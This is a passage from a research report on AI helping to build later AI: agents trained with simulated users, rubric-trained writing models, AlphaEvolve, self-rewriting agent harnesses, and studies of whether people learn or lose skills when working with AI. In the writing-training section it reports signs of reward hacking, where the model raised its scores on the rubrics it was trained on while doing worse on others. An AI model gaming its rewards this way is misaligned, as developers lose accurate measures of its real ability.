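| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.2% | 38.0% | 49.6% | 27.1% |
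| AutoInteract | 60.8% | 50.6% | 55.7% | 38.5% |

AutoInteract had the best average at both model sizes, and the larger model's gain on LiveCodeBench-Pro came entirely from the conversational problems. Those conversations follow the same five patterns as the training conversations, such as a late clarification or a series of failing examples. The largest gains therefore came where the test most resembled the training.

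SWE-Together is a more independent test, but the larger model improved only from 76 to 84 correct runs out of 218 (two per task), which could easily be chance. The benchmark is also not fully separate from the training data, since 48 of its 109 tasks come from SWE-chat, where AutoInteract learned its users' habits.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method from the smaller model's training to see which ones mattered. Without the conversations, the model's score on conversational problems fell from 43.2% to 29.2%. When an AI judge selected the training data instead of the automatic tests, the average across all three benchmarks fell from 34.0 to 25.0. Replacing the learned users with a single fixed prompt lowered that average only to 32.0. Most of the benefit came from spreading the requirements over a conversation and from reliable tests, and relatively little came from realistic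 users.

On SWE-Together, the simulated user had to correct both models more after training than before. The amount of correction rose from 3.78 to 6.58 for the smaller model and from 2.91 to 3.44 for the larger one. The smaller model also spent three times as long on each task, which may have given the user more to correct. Wu and colleagues found that better frontier agents generally needed fewer corrections.

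AutoInteract trains only the final reply, so the model gets no reward for asking a good question earlier or for noticing an ambiguity before anyone writes code. No real researchers or programmers took part in the tests, and every task had a known solution. In research, the person giving the instructions often does not know the answer and may send the agent in the wrong direction.

### From simulated users to real people

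Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether practising with simulated users makes an AI assistant more helpful to real ones. They trained copies of a small model, varying only the simulated user each copy practised with. They asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

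One copy had practised with a language model that was only instructed to play a user. People preferred this copy to the untrained original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Another copy had practised with a simulator trained on real users' messages, and people preferred it to the original 58% of the time.

In conversations with its own simulated user, the first copy's score from AI judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Suh and colleagues say this improvement did not carry over because the simulator behaved unrealistically, since language models playing users tend to be unusually cooperative and predictable.

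AutoInteract falls between these two designs. Its simulated user is a language model with instructions, but real sessions shaped both the instructions and the user profiles. In Suh and colleagues' automatic tests, giving the role-playing model varied personas narrowed the gap with the simulator trained on real messages. AutoInteract's reward also has an advantage, because a cooperative simulated user cannot make faulty code pass the tests.

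The choice of simulator may matter less for programming. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on mathematics and coding, perhaps because success there depends more on solving the problem than on the exchange with the user. The gap was widest in open-ended work such as creative writing. Choosing a research question is also open-ended, so success with code may be weak evidence of success there.

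### Benchmarks for research collaboration

Most tests of collaboration still use programming tasks. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), for example, converts 75 fully specified tasks into sessions with a simulated user. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to research, with 200 scientific tasks and a simulated researcher who holds context that the agent may need. In most tasks, the researcher first has to approve the agent's approach, then reviews the result and can ask for a revision.

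The benchmark scores the scientific result separately from the information the agent obtained. On tasks that withhold specific facts, Gemini 3 Flash recovered 90% of them and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 75%. Yet Gemini 3.7 Flash scored much higher overall, at 48 out of 100 against 32. An agent can evidently be good at getting information from a researcher and still do poor science with it.

Comparisons between models are hard to interpret because each model plays both the agent and the researcher. A low score could come from an unhelpful researcher. The four researcher profiles are also odd for this purpose because only one specialises in machine learning, while the others specialise in agronomy, electrical work and curriculum design. Giving the simulated researcher one of these profiles changed most models' average scores by less than two points.

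These benchmarks measure whether a person's input helps the agent finish a task, but not whether the agent helps the person choose a better problem or understand the result, both of which Weston and Foerster's proposal depends on.

### Learning to write for expert readers

Researchers must understand an agent's work before they can use it, so Li and colleagues treat clear writing as part of collaboration. Writing has no tests to run, so developers often have a language model judge it. To check such judges, Li and colleagues removed a section from a well-written paper, had a model write a replacement and asked the judge which version was better. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, each serving as both writer and judge, preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. When the judges used a rubric (a list of weighted criteria that a model had written for the section), the model's version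 scored higher every time. Training on these judgements would reinforce the way a model already writes.

Li and colleagues instead assume that the human version is better and look for criteria that rank it higher. One model writes rubrics, a judge scores both versions, and an optimiser revises the instructions for writing rubrics, concentrating on the cases where the human version lost. The system used eight papers for this and five others to check the results. On those five, the model's text initially scored 4.2 points higher than the human text, but after five rounds the human text scored 2.8 points higher. The early rubrics rewarded sections that crammed in material from the whole paper, while the later ones rewarded writers for selecting what belonged in that section.

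They then trained Qwen3.5-27B to score well on the new rubrics. For papers, they also derived a second set of rubrics from the faults that remained and trained the model again. In the final tests, human text is assigned a score of 10.

| Writing task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
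| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

Li and colleagues partly attribute the weak Wikipedia result to the judge used in training, which could not reliably distinguish good articles from poor ones. In their own blind comparison of texts from the trained and untrained models, they preferred the trained model's text 16 times to 2 for sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 for stories.

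The rubric scores probably overstate the trained model's ability, because it was trained on two of the three sets of rubrics used to grade papers. On the third, it tied with Claude Opus 5.5. There were also signs of reward hacking. After the first round of training on papers, the model's score rose on the rubrics it was trained on but fell from 10.4 to 7.0 on another set. In stories, its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human texts. Adding a reward based on countable features such as sentence length brought the average down to 20.

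The "expert" standard for papers depends partly on a model, because Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 picked the 13 best-written papers out of 400 for developing and testing the rubrics. The blind comparisons are better evidence, but there were few of them, and the method's inventors were the judges. Li and colleagues did not test whether researchers understood an experiment better, or caught more errors in it, when the trained model wrote the report.

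### Guidance as training data

Methods such as AutoInteract depend on records of people guiding AI. Baumann and colleagues suggest using their SWE-chat records to build benchmarks and simulated users, and to train the models that score outputs during reinforcement learning. The developers in SWE-chat chose to log their sessions publicly, so they are early adopters and may not be typical. They are also programmers, and records of research sessions would contain different kinds of judgement. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) predicts that AI will learn how scientific projects proceed, and where they get stuck, by taking part in routine work.

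Suppose a researcher tells an agent to abandon an experiment because the result would be uninformative. The log then contains the situation and a judgement that the agent failed to make. A developer can use this record to train the next agent to follow such advice. The developer can also train the agent to abandon such experiments unprompted, so that the researcher no longer needs to contribute that judgement.

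*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a training method in which the model drafts a response, predicts how the user will reply, and revises the draft before the user sees it. A model that could always predict a researcher's reply would not need to wait for it. Training the model on its predictions reduced the number of user replies by 8% on coding tasks and 17% on writing tasks, and the results improved.

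Most users would welcome this, since nobody benefits from repeating an instruction, and SWE-Together treats fewer corrections as better. But a count of corrections does not distinguish those that waste a researcher's time from those only the researcher could have made. Weston and Foerster want people to remain necessary, which would require researchers to move on to new judgements at least as fast as models learn the old ones. If researchers keep working through an agent that logs its sessions, developers can train on the new judgements too.

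## AI systems that improve the code, tools and data used to build them

AI systems can also directly improve what developers use to build later models, such as training code, training data, chips and the harnesses that turn models into agents. In most of this work, people choose the target and the measure of success, and the AI system then tries many changes on its own.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

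AlphaEvolve, which the AI laboratory Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, rewrites a program again and again to raise its score. The loop that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe amounts to this algorithm:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores.
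2. AlphaEvolve scores the starting program and stores it in a database.
3. It draws a parent program from the database, plus a few others as inspiration.
4. It puts these programs, their scores and any background material into a prompt.
5. A language model answers with edits, each of which names a passage of code and its replacement.
6. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent, which produces a child program.
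7. The evaluation function scores the child, beginning with small and easy tests so that faulty programs drop out early.
8. AlphaEvolve stores the child with its scores and goes back to step 3. When the computing budget runs out, it returns the best program.

The database keeps varied programs as well as the current best, so the search does not settle on one approach too early. The 2025 version used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. Results got worse when Novikov and colleagues made the model start from the original program every time, or when they used only a small model.

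### Training and inference code

Training a model and running it (inference) both consist largely of multiplying matrices, which are big grids of numbers. A kernel is a small program that performs one such operation on a chip. A fast kernel splits each multiplication into tiles that suit the chip's memory, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. Google's experts had written a rule for choosing the tile size. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a better one, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on real chips. They collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to work with, and tested the result on the other half. Tile size does not affect the mathematics, so a bad rule could slow the kernel down but could not make its output wrong.

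The best rule made the kernel 23% faster on average. Google put it into use, and the total training time of Gemini fell by 1%. These figures differ so much because the kernel was a small part of the work. If a component takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the total falls by

f × (1 − 1/s)

With a kernel speedup of s = 1.23 and a total saving of 1%, the kernel's share of training time, f, is about 5%, so even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only 5%. Still, 1% of a frontier training run is a lot of computing power. The search took days, whereas engineers had needed several months for such work.

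Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve the way it assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the available machines:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula tends to give a higher score to machines on which the job would use similar shares of both resources. Suppose a job needs half of the free processor capacity on each of two machines. On the first it also needs half of the free memory, so the score is −3. On the second it needs only a tenth of the free memory, so the score is −5.8 and the job goes to the first machine. Novikov and colleagues developed the formula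 in a simulator, tested it on newer workloads and then measured its effect across Google's machines. It recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. Some of that can go to AI research, but the benefit to the next model is indirect.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a kernel widely used for inference, by 32%. The evaluator compared each change with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

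Other organisations can now run searches of this kind. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a preview of AlphaEvolve for Google's cloud customers, and Google made it generally available in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists open-source systems built on the same idea, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Another open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method does not depend on Google's software.

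Claude models have quickly become better at speeding up training code. Anthropic gives each new model the same small training program to speed up. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times, but this doesn't show the best a person could do with more time. The speed-ups also depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and code that engineers have tuned for years would leave less to gain. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

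A model sometimes helps fix a problem that its own use caused. According to Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, which was more than its system for storing and merging code could handle. Claude helped build a replacement, while a team of seven people made the design decisions and reviewed every change. The new system removes a delay for the people and agents working on the next Claude, though it does not by itself make that model more capable.

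### Chip design

Google trains Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs. Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a programming language for hardware, and software then turns the description into a physical design. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the description of an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit, aiming to reduce the circuit's size and power use. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits. The change had to pass strict verification, and chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked.

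Google included AlphaEvolve's change in an upcoming TPU, but design software used later in the process had independently found the same saving. The finished chip would therefore probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. This case is stronger evidence that a model can make a correct change to a real circuit than that AlphaEvolve improved the chip.

A year later, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in the design of its next TPUs. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, said that one circuit it proposed was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to discard from a cache, a small and fast memory. That task had previously taken people months. Dean gave no figure for how much the circuit improved the chip, and these accounts all come from Google. Chip design is the slowest route to a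 better model because a new chip often takes years to design and must be manufactured before developers can train on it.

### Training data and environments

Data is harder to check than code because there is no simple measure of whether a question is worth learning from. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Meta that uses the results of two models as a substitute. The work started from more than 10,000 computer science papers. For each paper, an agent directs a "challenger" model to write a question, a reference answer and grading criteria. A weak model and a strong one each answer the question three times, and a judge scores the answers from 0 to 1.

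The agent accepts a question only if the strong model's average score is at least 0.65, the weak model's is below 0.5, and the gap between them is at least 0.2. Otherwise it sends the challenger feedback on what went wrong and requests a new question from another angle. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. Early questions tended to require only a general summary, which the weak model could manage, and 80% of failed rounds were due to questions that were too easy. Later questions were about particular steps in an algorithm or the details of an experiment.

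After a final quality check, Kulikov and colleagues had 1,300 questions. They trained the weak model on these by reinforcement learning, and trained another copy on 1,300 questions that the challenger had written in a single attempt. They then tested both copies on new questions of each kind:

| Training of the weak model | Score on single-attempt questions | Score on Autodata questions |
|---|---|---|
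| No further training | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Single-attempt questions | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Autodata questions | 0.77 | 0.63 |

The copy trained on Autodata questions did better even on the single-attempt questions, so it had not just adapted to one style. In law, the single-attempt questions were too hard rather than too easy. The weak model averaged only 0.16 on them and often scored zero, which gave reinforcement learning little signal to learn from. Autodata therefore made the legal questions easier, and the weak model's average rose to 0.28 before any training.

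Improvements to this tool reach a model directly, because the tool produces the data the model trains on. But the check on those improvements is weaker than the check on a kernel, because one model, Kimi-K2.6, directed the search, wrote the computer science questions, scored the answers during training and graded the final tests. If Kimi-K2.6's standard for a good answer is wrong, the trained model could learn that standard and still score well.

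The method also needs a strong model to show that a question can be answered, but a company training the most capable model has no stronger one to use. Kulikov and colleagues suggest using the same model in both roles and giving it more computing time or extra information in the strong role. In their related work on benchmarks, Li and colleagues did without the strong model. Their agent builds environments, each with files, instructions, a grading program and a reference solution. Before any other model tries the task, the system runs the reference solution through the grading program and sends the task back for repair if the solution scores below 0.9.

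This shows that a task can be solved, but not that it tests what the agent intended. In one environment, an AI reviewer found that supposedly neutral evidence files revealed the answers. In another case, the agent cited a textbook chapter but had saved only the home page of a university website.

### Why a good verifier matters so much

All of these systems search by trial and error, so they need to score many candidates. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of attempts from its language model and a check that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of attempts, and each evaluation can use about 100 hours of computing. At that rate, evaluating a thousand candidates takes 100,000 hours. A search for better ways of training a full-size model therefore has to score its candidates on small models, as researchers do, and the results may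 not hold at full size.

A search also needs an unusually reliable verifier, because it keeps whatever scores highest. If one candidate in a thousand gets an undeserved high score, the search is likely to find and keep it, which is how reward hacking arises. Random variation in the scores causes a similar problem, since the top scorer among many candidates is often just the luckiest.

Mathematics and low-level code avoid much of this. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in 56 years. A computer can check such a method exactly, and the evaluator ruled out rounding errors by first rounding every number in the method to a whole or half number.

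A verifier that takes little compute to run can still take a lot of work to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that these experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer it to valid solutions. They often could not state these in advance and worked them out from early results. Once the search is automatic, much of the human effort in a research laboratory goes into this work. Many decisions in AI research, such as whether a surprising result deserves another month of work, have no scoring rule.

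### Agents that rewrite their own harness

A harness is ordinary code, so a coding agent can edit its own harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and runs a benchmark to see whether the score goes up, instead of relying on the proofs that Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine required. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that began with a single agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files.

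In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. This agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. Each new agent first attempts ten tasks, and the more promising agents go on to 60 and then 200. Any agent that still runs and can edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

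After 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a coding benchmark that covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 31%. The agents had learned to view and edit part of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. The model's weights did not change. One run took about two weeks.

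The improved harness also worked with a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose only from 23% to 33%. So a developer can give the next model a harness that an earlier model improved, but how much it helps depends on the model.

A harness can improve a model's weights too. Zinner reports on an experiment in which a model with nine billion weights attempted tasks involving several apps. When it failed a training task, the researchers let it try again with harnesses designed for different kinds of failure, then trained it on the successful attempts. With its original harness, the trained model solved 62% of the test tasks, compared with 53% after standard training and 40% before training.

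AIDE², from the company Weco AI, rewrites a harness for AI research instead of general coding. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a codebase and a score to improve, for example for training a model, and a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. As Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, define it, the grade of a research agent a is its average result over T tasks:

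g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Each r is the score of the agent's chosen solution on data the agent has never seen, so it cannot tune the solution to the data used for grading. The budget prevents it from doing better just by spending more. The system keeps a rewrite only if the grade goes up.

Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks not used in the run, including one on weather forecasting, a subject the run had not covered. Two further runs kept fewer rewrites, two in one and four in the other.

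The original agent always built on its best solution so far and read its entire history at each step. The final agent alternated between five strategies, from cautious changes to complete rewrites, and read only a short summary of its history. Its prompts were 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, which left more of the budget for trying solutions.

One change, a rule meant to avoid lucky results, never affected which solution the agent chose. Another fixed a scoring program that failed a solution on every test case if a single case crashed. That fix may explain some of the increase in the grade, but it cannot explain the results on the four outside benchmarks.

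### Testing for recursive gain

A better tool makes the next model cheaper or more capable once. For the gains to compound, the improved system must also be better at making the next improvement. To test this, an experimenter gives the old system and the new one the same starting point, the same budget and the same measure of success, and compares how much each improves it. If G(A, x) is the average gain that system A achieves when it works on x, the condition is

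G(new, x) > G(old, x)

A higher score on ordinary tasks does not show that an AI system has become better at improving agents, because doing a task well and redesigning an agent may require different skills. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an explainer from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, concludes that AI systems have achieved lasting improvement and a closed loop within set limits, but that there is too little public evidence of recursive gain.

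AlphaEvolve and Gemini form a feedback loop, but the results do not show recursive gain. AlphaEvolve searches better with a better Gemini model, and it has cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and estimated that each turn of the loop takes months. A 1% saving in training time would hardly make the next Gemini noticeably better at programming. Anthropic's speed test comes closer to showing recursive gain in one respect, because each model gets the same code and newer models improve it more. But the test does not show why, since the newer models also benefited from more computing power and human research. The faster code was also produced only as an exercise.

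The Darwin Gödel Machine provides the best positive evidence that agents which improve at a benchmark also get better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system, in which improved agents made the modifications, with a version in which the original agent made all of them. In that version, the modified agents could still get better at the benchmarks, but progress soon tapered off, and the full system improved more on both benchmarks. The improved agents therefore seem to have been better at modifying agents than the original was. However, the original agent was deliberately simple and may have been easy to surpass. Modifying an agent is also a coding task, so skill at the benchmarks and skill at improving agents should be more closely related here than usual.

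During the eight-day AIDE² run, Weco's production agent wrote all the rewrites, so the improved agents were never used to improve other agents. Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test. They had the best agent from the first 50 steps rewrite a copy of itself for another 50 steps, and had the production agent rewrite the same starting agent for the same number of steps. They did each three times. The average final grade was 0.780 when the new agent did the rewriting and 0.782 when the production agent did.

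The new agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, which could mean that the new agent improves things faster. Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to conclude this, and they do not claim that either agent is the better improver. The run may still have made progress despite the tie, because the production agent came from two years of human work and the new agent descended from a much simpler one. If that simpler agent did worse in the same role, the run would have produced a better improver than it started with, though not one better than people had already built.

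*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The newer system guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform as a group. This is a better measure of the agent's ability to improve than a single benchmark score, but an agent can also have good descendants because it was a good starting point.

A decisive answer would require many more runs of AIDE², each with its own full set of outside benchmarks, because chance affects both of its loops. The same research agent can do well or badly on different attempts, and one lucky grade can send all later rewrites in the wrong direction. Srikanth and colleagues describe the cost of these extra runs as prohibitive.

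## Do researchers become more capable by working with AI?

Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to make both people and AI more capable, but they do not measure its effect on people.

A researcher could become more capable in three senses: doing more while using AI, knowing more afterwards, or contributing to ideas that neither the person nor the AI would have had alone. Productivity studies measure output while the AI is available. To measure learning, an experimenter has to test the person afterwards without the AI. To measure joint ideas, the experimenter has to compare what people and AI produce together with what each produces separately. Higher output by itself is not human improvement in the strict sense, because the gain may vanish without the tool, as it does for someone who adds faster only with a calculator.

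### What Go and chess players learned from stronger programs

The best evidence that experts can learn from AI comes from board games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat a former world champion at Go, and other superhuman programs followed by the end of 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they had a superhuman program called KataGo choose its own move, then estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. They scored the human's move as

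decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player scores 97%.

Decision quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before superhuman AI, the first move to depart from previously seen sequences scored about 0.6 percentage points lower than other moves. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and the others by about 0.6, so novel moves then scored almost as well as the others.

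Shin and colleagues found several signs that players had done more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have entered a new sequence by move 21. It rose even in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line.

Professionals normally play without AI help, so this is evidence of learning. But the study compares play before and after AI, with no comparison group of players unexposed to it, and other changes in professional Go may have contributed. Because the score uses KataGo's move as the standard, it can show people getting closer to the program's level but is poorly suited to detecting human ideas better than the program's. The rise in novelty is therefore only weak evidence of joint ideas.

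Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people specific ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They assumed that its network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. To find that direction, they looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values, ‖v‖₁, that met a set of constraints defining the concept. Keeping the sum small removes irrelevant information. They then discarded concepts that they could not teach to another AI system or that added nothing to what human games already contain.

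Four grandmasters took part in the human test, including three rated between 2700 and 2800, among the world's best. Each solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
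| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated to e3. In some continuations, that weakness lets White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on this concept before seeing the analysis, and in two of four new ones afterwards. A grandmaster did not learn another concept, playing for space while a pawn down, and found the right move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

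Together, the four grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's analysis, so practice or easier puzzles may explain part of the gain. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but played another. Schut and colleagues did not test whether the players won more games. Still, the result makes it plausible that a few hours with a stronger system can teach something to people at the top of their field.

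Chess and Go are unusually good settings for learning from AI. A player can use a program to get a clear evaluation of any position, and then has to play the next game without it. Researchers seldom get such clear feedback on a research plan, and they can usually hand the next task to the AI.

### What people fail to learn when AI does the work

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how access to AI affects programmers who need a new skill. They randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. One group had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

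The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The AI group was not significantly faster. Its members ran into a median of one error, compared with three in the other group, and the largest gap on the quiz was in debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned from having to resolve their own errors.

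They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
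| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI check and repair the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The programmers who kept trying to understand the code learned far more, even when AI had written it. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference. But the groups were tiny and people chose how they worked, so the best learners may have been more curious or skilled to begin with.

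Other experiments show a similar difference between people who ask AI for answers and people who ask for hints or clarification. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then all worked without it on the last three problems. People who had used AI solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%. Among the AI users, those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Both groups of AI users had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but they too had chosen how to use the AI.

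*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues in which AI made no difference on average to what programming students learned, though it seems to have helped some and hurt others. Students who had it generate solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more deeply.

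Researchers will go on having AI, but a test without it can still measure skills that matter when they use it. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging and conceptual understanding, which a person needs in order to notice that an agent has gone wrong. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because forgetting a library's syntax matters little if an agent writes the code.

Coding agents take over more of the work than chat assistants do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students, including some doctoral students, build a small web game. Some students used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group produced more accurate websites in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code.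 When all the students then had to extend their games without the agent, the agent group did not do much better, although they had started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them.

Students who pasted in the task description and accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code least. Beginners using the agent handed in code as accurate as stronger programmers' code but understood less of it. A supervisor who looked only at the finished code would miss this difference. The agent's users reported understanding less but still preferred it because it was quick and easy.

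Highly skilled people may use AI differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to two elite contests. The study attributes the difference to contests without AI selecting people who use it to support their practice instead of replacing it. AI companies recruit from a similarly select group, so results from ordinary students may exaggerate the risk to the people these companies hire. A company that hires on the basis of AI-assisted work might no longer select for people who use AI this way.

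### Whether established skills fade

The experiments with programmers concern skills people had yet to acquire, but medicine provides some evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. In the following three months, the rate in procedures without AI was 22.4%.

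The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But Budzyń and colleagues did not randomise anything, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could have lowered the rate.

A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

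| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Without it, they were no better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage. If AI did not help them, they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The two studies also measured different things over different periods, so the Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. But it does make the evidence mixed, so deskilling among experts is possible but not an established effect of using AI.

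### Researchers who work with agents

There is almost no direct evidence on AI researchers. The recent studies mostly record what researchers say about their work, and none tests whether they know more or have better judgment after months of working with AI.

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Atlas*, based on interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers, many of them in AI. The interviewees' agents worked unattended for anything from minutes to more than 19 hours, and researchers typically took between half an hour and more than two hours to make sense of a run. All 12 had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why. Suh and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary agent that runs 46 experiments overnight, dropping four of six model families and adopting a scoring rule that discards partly correct answers. A researcher who misses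 those choices could learn something false from the findings.

Some of the researchers had built their own remedies. One kept a file of research aims that the agent had to consult at every review, and another kept a map of hypotheses and the evidence for and against each. Suh and colleagues built a tool that displays an agent's decisions as a tree and links them to its results. In a test, 14 researchers reported understanding a run better with this tool than with an ordinary chat workspace. These are self-ratings, and people can feel they understand more when they don't.

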